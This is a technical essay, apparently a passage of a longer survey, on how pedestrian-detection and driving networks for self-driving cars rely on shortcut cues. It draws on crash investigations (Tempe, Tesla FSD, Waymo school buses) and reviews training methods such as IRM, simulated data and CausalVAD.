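A tester can measure how much a model's stated reason affects its response by changing the image and the text separately. In an invented example, a pedestrian steps out, the model generates text saying that it will yield, and the planned speed drops from 40 to 10 km/h. If the tester keeps the pedestrian in the image but changes the text to "the road is clear", the speed still drops to 13 km/h. If the road is empty but the text about yielding remains, the speed drops only to 36 km/h. The original explanation was accurate, but the image alone accounts for 27 km/h of the 30 km/h drop.

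A driving model that still brakes after generating a false statement would be safer than one whose path always follows its text. Weak coupling between text and path is mainly a problem for people who rely on the explanation to predict what the car will do next.

### How much weight an assessor can give this evidence

Internal inspection is better at finding a shortcut than at ruling one out. If a reliable attribution map repeatedly highlights the zebra crossing, engineers know to edit the crossing in their next test scenes. A map that highlights the pedestrian is much less informative, because the network may be using the wrong property of that person. A successful probe is weak evidence that the network uses a property until an intervention shows that the property affects the output. Even then, the result applies only to the network tested, because a retrained copy may use different cues.

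An assessor should treat a model's stated reason for an action as a claim to test. The reason is evidence of what caused the action when editing it has changed the action as expected, in the same model and in similar scenes. Without such tests, a written explanation in a crash log doesn't establish why the car acted as it did.

*Drive the Thoughts* checks during driving whether a model's stated reasons agree with its planned actions. This can catch some faults, such as a plan to accelerate alongside a stated intention to yield. It would miss an undetected pedestrian if the model's text described the road as clear and the car drove on, because the text and the action would agree.

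## Track tests, crash investigations and recalls

Three American bodies publish records of how real vehicles behave around pedestrians. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, tests cars on a track. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual crashes, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects that can lead to recalls. Their records describe what a whole vehicle did, but most contain too little about its software to explain why.

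### A dummy in reflective clothing

Many ordinary cars brake automatically for pedestrians. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested this function for the IIHS in three 2023 models, using an adult dummy dressed in different clothes. Each car approached at 40 km/h in the dark as the dummy moved across a crosswalk from either the near or the far side. All three cars used cameras, and two also had radar.

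The dummy wore one of four outfits: black clothing, white clothing, black clothing with a reflective running jacket, or black clothing with reflective strips 3 cm wide at the joints and along the limbs. The strips are meant to help human drivers, who recognise a person more easily when the moving joints stand out. The researchers also tested the crosswalk unlit, at 10 lux and at 20 lux, the level that US federal guidance recommends.

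The table gives the average reduction in speed before impact in tests with low-beam headlights. A reduction of 100% means that the car avoided the dummy.

| Dummy's clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 (0 / 10 / 20 lux) | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | None when unlit, some when lit | 30% / 31% / 84% | 100% |
| White | None when unlit, some when lit | About 34% at every level | 100% |
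| Black with reflective jacket | None | 53% / 58% / 62% | 100% |
| Black with reflective strips | None | None | 100% in all runs but one |

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the CX-5 in 88% and the Forester in one run out of 53. Overall, the cars hit the dummy in 59% of the 167 runs. These percentages don't estimate how often the cars would hit people on a street, because the researchers chose difficult conditions and gave each combination equal weight, however rare it is in traffic.

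On an unlit road, the CX-5 slowed by 30% for a dummy in plain black but didn't slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips, which make a person easier for humans to see. Dazzle from reflective material probably doesn't explain this, because the car slowed more for the reflective jacket than for plain black. Kidd and Spivey suggest that strips on black clothing may look like separate pieces instead of a complete human form. The CR-V didn't slow for either the jacket or the strips, so reflective material in general could be the problem for that car.

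These results are consistent with a detector that learned what people look like from too narrow a range of clothing. A person's outline is a valid cue, but a detector that needs an unbroken outline will fail when clothing breaks it up. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because the researchers had no access to the software or its training data, and they leave open whether the hardware or the algorithms were at fault. The study also covers only three cars, with at most three runs per combination, and includes no significance tests.

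The Forester's results show that equipment already on sale could do the task. Its average speed reduction of 98% implies that it barely slowed in the one run it failed, when the dummy wore strips at 10 lux. It passed another run in the same conditions, so even the best of the three systems was not completely consistent.

### What the dummy can't test

According to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, the adult and child dummies in the standard IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers. In the institute's earlier night-time ratings, the Forester earned the top grade, "superior", and the CR-V earned "advanced". The CR-V's grade was a poor predictor of how the car would respond to a reflective jacket.

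A standard dummy makes cars easier to compare, but it gives developers a single appearance to optimise for. Kidd and Spivey warn that fixed requirements for dummies may encourage carmakers to design detectors too narrowly, and recommend testing with more varied clothes. Detectors tuned to the Caltech dataset had a similar weakness.

In the clothing study, the dummy always used a crosswalk, so a system that braked only for people on crosswalks could have passed every run. The dummy also never waited at the kerb, so the car didn't have to predict whether a person would step out, and no run tested for unnecessary braking. A system that stopped for every human shape near the road would have scored perfectly but been unusable in a city.

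A fuller test could put the same dummy on a crosswalk and on a stretch of road without one, keeping the speed, lighting and clothing the same. If the car braked later where there was no crosswalk, that would be evidence that it relied on the markings. Engineers could also have the dummy approach the kerb and stop, to check whether the car can tell this from crossing.

### Tempe: a pedestrian the system never recognised

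On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk where she crossed. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo XC90, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

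The system detected objects with lidar, radar and cameras, and classified each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a typical goal for that class, such as following the lane, and from the object's previous positions (its tracking history). If the classification changed, the system discarded the tracking history. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other", so it treated them as stationary.

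| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
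| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was crossing the road the whole time, but each time the system reclassified her, it lost the record of her movement. When a classification lasted long enough for some history to build up, the system combined that history with the goal it assumed for a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the lane next to the car's. It didn't predict a path into the car's lane until 1.2 seconds before impact.

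A correct prediction could have prevented the crash even well after the system first detected the woman. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly the braking could build up. From about 72 km/h, those limits imply a stopping distance of roughly 42 m. By the NTSB's figures, the car was about 46 m from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash, when the system classified the woman as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. If the system had predicted her path correctly then and braked at once, the car could have stopped just in time.

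By the time the system recognised an emergency, it could no longer prevent the collision by braking within its limits. The system first suppressed braking for one second, which Uber intended as time to rule out a false alarm or for the operator to take over. It then sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 63 km/h.

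### Was the error learned or written?

Uber's engineers hand-coded several of the rules that contributed to the crash. The software discarded an object's tracking history when its class changed, suppressed braking for a second and assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. Retraining the classifier to recognise the woman as a pedestrian might have prevented the crash, but the same rules would still have applied to other unusual objects.

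The cause of the changing classifications is less clear. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the classes the system assigned but doesn't explain how Uber built or trained the classifier. People pushing bicycles could easily have been rare in its training data. That would fit a failure under distribution shift, but it is only a guess.

The NTSB's reports also don't fully explain why the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Investigators wrote that this was because she was not at a crosswalk and the design didn't consider jaywalkers. But they also describe how the system treated people it had classified as pedestrians away from crosswalks. It gave them no explicit goal, but it could still predict a crossing from their speed if the classification stayed the same. So being away from a crosswalk can't always have prevented the correct classification, unless the classifier also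 used location in some way the reports don't describe.

The Tempe crash is still the clearest public case of a driving system that depended on the presence of a crosswalk, the cue in the two-town example. The documented dependence was in hand-written rules for path prediction. A learned shortcut could have produced the same behaviour, so an engineer who saw only the crash would not know whether to change the training data or the code.

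Uber later changed the system to keep an object's history when its class changed, removed the one-second suppression and allowed hard braking even when a crash was unavoidable. It also stopped switching off Volvo's own emergency braking when Uber's system was driving. At the NTSB's request, Uber reran the recorded sensor data through the newer software. According to the company, this version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 m away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The newer software included other, unspecified changes, so the simulation doesn't show which one made the difference. The improved classification suggests that Uber had changed more than the rules for paths and braking.

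The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. The fleet's earlier crashes had given no direct warning of this failure. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and none involved the test car hitting a pedestrian.

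### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a camera-only driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. In mid-2021, when Tesla began to phase out radar, it added software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. Its purpose is similar to that of an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. In one of them, on 28 November 2023, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. By then it had identified nine crashes, and it estimated that the inquiry covered 3,203,754 vehicles.

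NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes investigators reviewed, Tesla's FSD either didn't detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the failures were not limited to pedestrians.

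Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. As of March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and was preparing to examine six more recent incidents.

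The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The published documents don't give a crash rate. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for the monthly mileage with FSD engaged, which investigators would need to calculate one (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

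These crashes fit a distribution shift in what the camera records, but nothing published so far shows that the network relied on a shortcut. Glare can make a pedestrian invisible in an image, in which case more training won't help, but another sensor could. If the pedestrian is still visible, the network may miss them because it trained on too few images with glare, and more varied training data might help.

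One way to separate these explanations is to show people the original camera images and ask whether they can find the pedestrian or vehicle that FSD missed. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the crash videos, with and without annotations. It has also asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. In addition, it has requested the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers that document, whose contents are not public, relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using only cameras.

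The pedestrian's death is also weak evidence about end-to-end models, because it happened before Tesla introduced its single driving network with version 12 in 2024. The later crashes may involve different software, and the documents don't attribute any of them to a particular network or training method.

The inquiry was still open in August 2026, when NHTSA gave Tesla more time to provide some answers, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, published in November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) described three more fatal crashes in which one of Tesla's two driver-assistance systems was reportedly active. They also raised the problem of redactions in the federal records, which limit what outsiders can learn from such cases. A report that a system was engaged doesn't establish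 that it caused the crash, let alone which cue it used.

### Waymo and the stopped school bus

In every American state, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a driverless Waymo passing such a bus. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation the next month.

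The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 similar violations since the start of the school year. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that one car passed moments after a student had walked in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Atlanta's school district knew of six violations.

Waymo updated its software by 17 November 2025 and filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the violations to features meant to stop the company's cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features could treat a car that was correctly yielding to a school bus as an obstruction and make the car drive on to clear the path.

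By this account, two intended behaviours conflicted and the wrong one took priority. The cars had usually recognised that they should yield, so a failure to detect the bus was not the main problem. Waymo doesn't specify whether the decision to proceed came from a rule written by engineers or from a learned network. The features had existed earlier, but according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), the recall covered only software from 20 August 2025 onwards. That release probably changed how the features worked.

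No published evidence shows a learned shortcut here. To look for one, a tester could keep the bus stationary and change only its lights and stop arm. The car should stay stopped while they are active and may go once they are not. If it drove on after the same wait in both cases, it would be responding to the delay instead of the signals.

The update did not end the violations. By 1 December, Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin, a district spokesman told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The district had asked the company to suspend service while children got on and off buses, but Waymo refused. Later that month, its chief safety officer told KSAT that the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, but he gave no figures for either group (*Waymo recalls certain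 models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 to examine whether the remedy had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had declared the fix complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Both statements can be true if the company made further changes during the winter or the incidents stopped for some other reason. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that the agency is also trying to identify what caused the later incidents.

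Some reports, including *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026), wrongly place all 19 Austin violations after the November update. The district's letter counted violations since the beginning of the school year, so some must have happened before the update. Those earlier violations show that a repair was necessary, but they can't be used to judge whether it worked.

Human error contributed to at least one later violation. In January 2026, a Waymo car asked remote staff for help and passed a school bus after an employee gave it a wrong answer. Wilson reports that the employee misidentified the bus, but Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, says the employee wrongly confirmed that no children were present. The NTSB is investigating an incident on 12 January along with others in Austin and has not determined the probable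 cause. Investigators who counted every violation as a driving-software error would overestimate how much retraining could achieve.

### A child near a school, a flood and closed lanes

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Head Topics reports that the child was a nine-year-old girl who had just got out of a car in a line of stopped traffic. She had minor injuries. The Waymo was travelling at about 27 km/h in a 40 km/h school zone. NHTSA is investigating whether the car drove carefully enough for a school at drop-off time.

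Better detection can't prevent every crash of this kind. Suppose a car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s². It needs about 8 m to stop from 27 km/h, but only about 3 m from 15 km/h. If a child appears 5 m ahead from behind another vehicle, the car can stop in time at 15 km/h, but at 27 km/h it will hit her even if it recognises her immediately.

In such a case, the car has to slow down before the child is visible, using context such as the school, the time of day and the line of parked or stopped cars. These cues are good reasons to expect that a child might step out, even though they don't show that a particular child is about to. Training a planner to ignore all context in order to prevent shortcuts could make this situation more dangerous. The published facts are too sparse to determine what the Waymo car's software predicted or whether a shortcut played a part.

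Two other problems in 2026 concerned places that a car should not enter. In late April, according to Head Topics, an empty Waymo in San Antonio drove onto a flooded road. Its system had detected that the water might be too deep, but the car only slowed and didn't stop. By that account, the car detected the hazard but responded too weakly. Waymo removed roads with a high flood risk from its service area while it worked on a fix. This narrows the operational design domain but doesn't by itself improve how the car handles water.

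Waymo's cars also entered closed construction zones at least 13 times within five weeks, in two operating areas. The first incident was in Phoenix in early April, when a car drove past a sign closing a ramp. More followed on San Francisco Bay Area freeways in May, even though Waymo had restricted freeway driving, and they led to a recall of over 3,000 vehicles. The cars may have relied too heavily on the usual road layout, which would be consistent with a learned shortcut. They may also have failed to detect the signs and barriers, or followed a faulty rule about closures. We can't tell which from the aggregator's account.

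### What a fleet's crash rate can tell

Waymo points to its overall record in response to these incidents. According to company figures cited by NPR, its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with pedestrian injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates. Waymo also claims "twelve times fewer" pedestrian-injury crashes, which is the same result, because a twelfth of the human rate is a reduction of about 92%.

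A fleet's crash rate is its number of crashes divided by the distance driven, which can be compared with the same rate for human drivers. For example, a hypothetical fleet with 10 pedestrian-injury crashes in 100 million miles has a rate of 0.1 per million miles. If the human rate is 1.2, the fleet has 92% fewer crashes over the same distance. Waymo has driven enough miles for its crash record to provide some evidence of how safe its cars are. According to NHTSA, they had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week.

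Robotaxi crash rates per mile should be compared with those of human drivers on similar streets at similar times, because pedestrian crashes are more common on a busy city street than on an empty suburban road. Otherwise, a company could appear safer just because it avoids difficult roads or bad weather. The two groups also need the same definition of a crash. Many minor collisions between human drivers never reach the police, whereas a robotaxi company has sensor records of nearly everything its cars touch. Counting only crashes with injuries reduces this difference, but people can still fail to report minor injuries.

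The percentages come from Waymo, which has a commercial interest in them. NPR reports that outside analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* support the company's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers, but it doesn't describe their methods. The figures apply only to Waymo and can't be used to judge Tesla, whose system relies on human supervision and different sensors.

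If the advantage is anywhere near 92%, it is strong evidence that any shortcuts in Waymo's networks don't often lead to pedestrian injuries under its current operating conditions. The figure also comes from closed-loop driving among real pedestrians, unlike a score on recordings. However, it measures the entire service, including lidar, mapped routes, emergency braking and remote staff, so a pedestrian predictor could make many mistakes that other parts of the system prevent from becoming crashes.

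Automatic braking, like a detector, can fail in particular conditions even if its average performance is good. A 2022 study by Cicchino, cited by Kidd and Spivey, found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduced police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27%, but it had no such benefit on unlit roads at night, where the risk of a pedestrian's death is highest.

A driverless fleet could injure fewer pedestrians overall than human drivers would, but more of those wearing reflective strips. Suppose human drivers would have injured 100 pedestrians over a given distance, including one wearing strips, and the fleet injures eight, including four wearing strips. The fleet's overall injury rate is 92% lower, but its rate for people wearing strips is four times as high. Analysts would need crash and exposure data broken down by clothing to detect this, and even a large fleet might have too few cases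 for a reliable comparison.

A crash rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that injures no one. When Waymo filed its recall over cars illegally passing stopped school buses, it reported no collisions from those violations, so they had no effect on its pedestrian-injury figures. They came to light through video and reports from school districts, which counted violations whether or not the car hit anyone.

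## Training experiments meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts

Once engineers have found a shortcut, they can try to remove it by changing the training data, the training objective, the network or the sensors. Researchers have tested each of these approaches, though often on data without pedestrians.

### More data, and data that breaks the shortcut

Suppose a company has 10,000 recordings in which everyone who crosses does so at a zebra crossing and nobody else is near one. As in the two-town example, predictions based on whether a person steps towards the road are right 80% of the time. A rule that uses only the zebra crossing makes no errors on these recordings, while a rule that uses only the step makes 2,000. With a million recordings of the same kind, the first rule still makes no errors and the second makes 200,000, so the extra data does not make training favour the step.

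Now the company adds 100 exceptions, people who cross away from a zebra crossing or wait beside one. The zebra rule makes 100 errors and the step rule makes 2,020. The step rule makes fewer errors only after the company adds more than 2,500 exceptions, a fifth of the enlarged dataset. A small number of exceptions is enough when the better cue is almost as reliable as the shortcut. If the step rule were always right, both rules would fit the original recordings perfectly, and only the zebra rule would get the 100 exceptions wrong.

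Developers can also give the exceptions more weight. Counting each of the 100 exceptions 26 times would make training favour the step, although a large network might just memorise those 100 people.

Engineers may not know which recordings are exceptions to a shortcut. Just Train Twice is a method meant to find them automatically. It trains an ordinary network, then trains a second one with extra copies of the examples that the first got wrong. In their study of generative classifiers, Li and colleagues compared it with ordinary training, choosing all settings without information about the shortcut. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst group was 32.2% with ordinary training and 32.9% with Just Train Twice. On tumour images from an unfamiliar hospital, accuracy fell from 78.3% with ordinary training to 65.8% with Just Train Twice. This may be because the examples a network gets wrong include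 blurred and mislabelled ones as well as those that break a shortcut.

Developers can also alter the training images at random. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes this as removing features. For example, if developers randomly recolour pedestrians' coats, coat colour stops being a useful cue. Randomly deleting stationary road users, which helped the trajectory predictors in *Causal Agents*, works in a similar way. But random alteration only removes cues that the developers thought to alter, and altering a relevant one, such as the distance to the car, would teach the model to ignore it.

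The best evidence that varied training images improve pedestrian detection is still the EuroCity Persons result, in which a detector trained on images from 31 cities did slightly better on CityPersons than one trained on CityPersons itself. Announcements by developers such as Waymo or Wayve that their cars can drive in a new city or country are harder to interpret, because the company may have collected local recordings, mapped the streets or retrained the network before launch. To judge how well the original training transferred, outsiders would need the model's results in the new location from before it was trained on any local data.

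### Simulated pedestrians

Simulators can supply exceptions to a shortcut when real ones are rare or dangerous to record. For *Gating Syn-to-Real Knowledge for Pedestrian Crossing Prediction in Safe Driving*, Bai, Fang and colleagues (2024) generated 3,181 clips in the CARLA simulator, each with one pedestrian. The pedestrian crosses in 1,226 of them. The clips cover day, sunset and night, and sunny, cloudy and rainy weather, including conditions missing from the PIE dataset.

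Simply adding these clips to PIE's training data made the predictor's F1 and precision worse. Bai and colleagues therefore transferred information from the simulator in three separate ways:

- A "teacher" network learns from the movement of simulated bounding boxes. A smaller "student" network then trains on real boxes and learns to match the teacher's internal features and its forecasts of where each box will go.
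- A style module gives real images the lighting and weather of simulated ones.
- A third module aligns real images with the simulator's depth maps and object maps. One part of the network tries to tell the real and simulated features apart, while the rest learns to produce features that it can't tell apart.

A "gate", a small set of learned weights, controls how much each of the three contributes to a prediction. After training, the model needs only real images and boxes.

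| Simulated information used | AUC on PIE | F1 on PIE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Image style | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Depth and object maps | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Box movement | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| All three | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Most of the gain came from box movement, and each image method lowered both scores when used alone. Bai and colleagues explain that simulated boxes resemble real ones much more closely than simulated images resemble real images.

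These scores come from the same dataset that supplied the real training clips, so they don't measure performance after a shift. On JAAD's behaviour subset, the full method had an AUC of 0.68, below the 0.70 listed for a predictor that used no simulated data.

Bai and colleagues ran a harder test on 50 crash videos from another dataset, DADA-2000, in which the recording car hits a crossing pedestrian. They also labelled 100 people in these videos who did not cross. The model's accuracy was 66%, slightly below the roughly 67% it would have scored by always answering "not crossing". Its AUC was 0.68, so it had some ability to rank crossers above non-crossers, but far less than on PIE. With only 50 crossers, the margin of error on that AUC is roughly ±0.09.

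The poor result is more striking because, in 86% of the crash videos, the pedestrian appeared suddenly and was already crossing during the half second that the model observed, whereas on PIE the model had to predict a crossing one to two seconds ahead. But the crash test didn't include a version trained without simulated data, so it can't show whether that data helped or hurt.

CARLA also has no model of how pedestrians decide to cross. The researchers chose each person's starting point and destination by hand. A network can learn from these clips how a crossing looks from a car, but not which gap in traffic a person will accept, because the simulated pedestrians never judged gaps. *Deep Virtual-to-Real Distillation for Pedestrian Crossing Prediction* (Bai, Fang and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version of the approach, which used 4,667 virtual videos for training and also aimed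 to transfer information about pedestrian movement. To teach gap acceptance, developers could control simulated pedestrians with one of the mechanistic models fitted to measured behaviour, but any errors in that model would carry over to the predictor.

### Looking for what stays the same across cities

If recordings come from several cities, differences between the cities can help expose a shortcut. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), that uses these differences during training. The paper's example is a network that tells cows from camels by the landscape. If 80% of the cows in one set of photographs stand on grass and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass varies, so the network should discard it. The usual practice of pooling and shuffling the photographs loses this information.

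Ideally, IRM finds features for which the same final classifier is the best possible one in every environment. That is hard to compute, so the practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, Φ is the model's output, w is a number that scales the output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If scaling the output would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope of that loss with respect to w isn't zero, and a penalty is added.

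Suppose the zebra is 95% reliable in one training town and 85% reliable in another, while the step is 80% reliable in both. With equal numbers of recordings from each town, ordinary training gives the zebra a log-odds weight of 2.20, which corresponds to 90% reliability. The right weight is 2.94 in the first town and 1.73 in the second, so the penalty applies in both. A model that uses only the step, with a weight of 1.39, incurs no penalty in either town. If λ is large enough, training should favour this model, even though it is less accurate in both towns than a model that uses the zebra.

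Invariant risk minimization (IRM) depends on how much the training towns differ. If zebra markings were a 95% reliable sign in both towns that a pedestrian would cross, the relation would look stable and IRM would keep it. Recordings from ten similar cities could therefore be less useful than recordings from two very different ones.

The ideal invariant predictor is a stationary point of the training objective, meaning that small changes to it bring no immediate improvement. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) argues on theoretical grounds that this is misleading reassurance, because training can also stop at other stationary points, some of which may use the shortcut.

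Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine training methods on seven image collections, training 45,900 networks. In each test, they withheld one environment, trained on the others and gave every method the same amount of tuning. When they chose settings by accuracy in familiar environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy in the withheld environments, invariant risk minimization (IRM) averaged 66.0% and the best method averaged 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, however they chose the settings.

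One of the seven collections, Coloured MNIST, consists of handwritten digits whose colour is a cue that changes between environments. IRM was 51.8% accurate on it, about the same as ordinary training (52.0%). When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using data from the withheld environment, IRM reached 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM could therefore find a better solution, but the researchers couldn't use accuracy on familiar data to identify the settings that produced it. A developer with no recordings from the new city would have the same problem.

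Later work mostly agrees that such methods give little advantage. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that when the colour cue reverses in a test on coloured digits, ordinary training was right 21.1% of the time and IRM 21.5%. The paper's own method reached 59.9%, so improvement is possible in this artificial test. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, recommend ordinary training with limits on the model's complexity, chosen by withholding one training environment at a time. For a pedestrian predictor, that would mean leaving each city out of training in turn and choosing the settings that work best on the omitted cities.

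None of these tests used driving recordings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that some of the datasets were realistic, since few people need a network trained on photographs to recognise cartoons. They suggested that self-driving cars in different cities would be a better test.

### Subtracting the context inside a planner

IRM needs recordings sorted by environment. CausalVAD, a modified version of the end-to-end planner VAD, instead tries to find the misleading contexts by itself. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, base it on a formula from causal inference called backdoor adjustment:

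P(Y | do(S)) = Σ P(Y | S, Z = z) · P(Z = z), summed over all contexts z

Here Y is the driving decision, S is something in the scene, such as a pedestrian at the kerb, and Z is a context that affects both, such as a junction. "do(S)" means deliberately placing the pedestrian at the kerb instead of waiting for one to appear.

In an invented example, 90% of kerbside pedestrians are at junctions. Drivers brake for 80% of the pedestrians at junctions and 30% of those elsewhere, so they brake for 75% overall. If 40% of driving happens at junctions, the formula gives 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%. The 25-point difference arises because pedestrians are more concentrated at junctions than driving is.

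This calculation requires a list of the contexts that matter, which nobody has for real driving, so Tang and colleagues build a substitute. They run an already trained VAD over the training recordings and collect its internal descriptions of objects, map elements and moving road users. A clustering algorithm groups these descriptions into 19 typical patterns. They then train a new planner from scratch, with extra modules that estimate the part of each description these patterns can predict and subtract some of that part. The planner might then give less weight to the fact that vehicles in straight lanes usually continue straight, and more weight to a vehicle that is starting to cut in.

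The table below compares CausalVAD with VAD-tiny, the smaller version of VAD on which it is based. All rows except the last show average path errors on nuScenes.

| Test | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 0.75 m | 0.55 m |
| Turning | 1.07 m | 0.69 m |
| All scenes, correct speed input | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| Speed input set to zero | 6.94 m | 4.80 m |
| Speed input set to 100 m/s | 18.31 m | 6.01 m |
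| Map features heavily corrupted | 2.35 m | 0.86 m |
| Closed-loop runs completed successfully | 14.2% | 19.4% |

CausalVAD has lower errors than VAD-tiny throughout, including on ordinary scenes, so the relative increases in error are a better guide to whether it depends less on shortcuts. On turns, which are rare in nuScenes, VAD-tiny's error was 43% higher than on straight roads, while CausalVAD's was only 25% higher. Corrupting the map features more than tripled VAD-tiny's error but raised CausalVAD's by about 60%. Both results suggest that CausalVAD depends less on the usual pattern of the road.

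The evidence on ego speed is weaker. Setting the speed to zero multiplied VAD-tiny's error by 9.4 and CausalVAD's by 8.9, so the two planners were almost equally sensitive. Their errors differed clearly only when the speed was set to an unrealistic 100 m/s. The paper's supplement also describes the VAD-tiny baseline as having no ego-status inputs, which is hard to reconcile with its response to a false speed. Perhaps the planner still uses speed to align successive images.

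CausalVAD succeeded in about one in five closed-loop runs on Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark, compared with 48.6% for a recent planner called DriveMoE. Training may explain part of that gap, because CausalVAD learned only from nuScenes, while Tang and colleagues describe DriveMoE as specifically optimised for closed-loop performance. Even so, a lower error on recordings brought only a small improvement once the planner controlled the car.

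Tang and colleagues describe their method as an approximation of backdoor adjustment and don't claim it proves that the planner has identified causes. The modules are designed on the assumption that the effect of context simply adds to the useful signal and that the clusters capture the contexts that matter. The training loss is the same as VAD's, so it still rewards the network for using the human driver's braking if that helps it match the recordings. Pedestrian crossings are among the map elements used to form the clusters, so the modules could also subtract information that a careful driver would use. Tang and colleagues discuss a detector that recognises pedestrians by the pushchairs near them, but none of their tests measures performance on pedestrians separately.

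NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 on written causal explanations. This improved the model's driving but did not show that the explanations determined its actions.

### Classifiers that model the whole input

Generative classifiers change the training objective more radically. Li and colleagues also tested them on other image collections, where their advantage was smaller than on Waterbirds but still clear. Accuracy on tumour images from a new hospital rose from 78.3% to 90.8%. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and few blond people were men, worst-group accuracy rose from 50.5% to 69.4%. On satellite images from later years, accuracy for the worst region rose from 27.5% to 35.8%.

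Unlike the image tests, one test on online comments used the same architecture for both objectives, and it showed that the objective itself affected accuracy. Worst-group accuracy was 61.4% with the generative objective and 35.7% with the standard one. On familiar comments, however, the generative objective was considerably less accurate, at 79.8% compared with 91.4%.

Whether a generative classifier would help with crossing prediction depends on which cue is most consistent in the training data. Li and colleagues found that, on an artificial dataset, a generative classifier nearly ignored a shortcut when the useful feature was very consistent. When they made the useful feature much noisier, the generative classifier did worse than the standard one on both familiar and shifted data.

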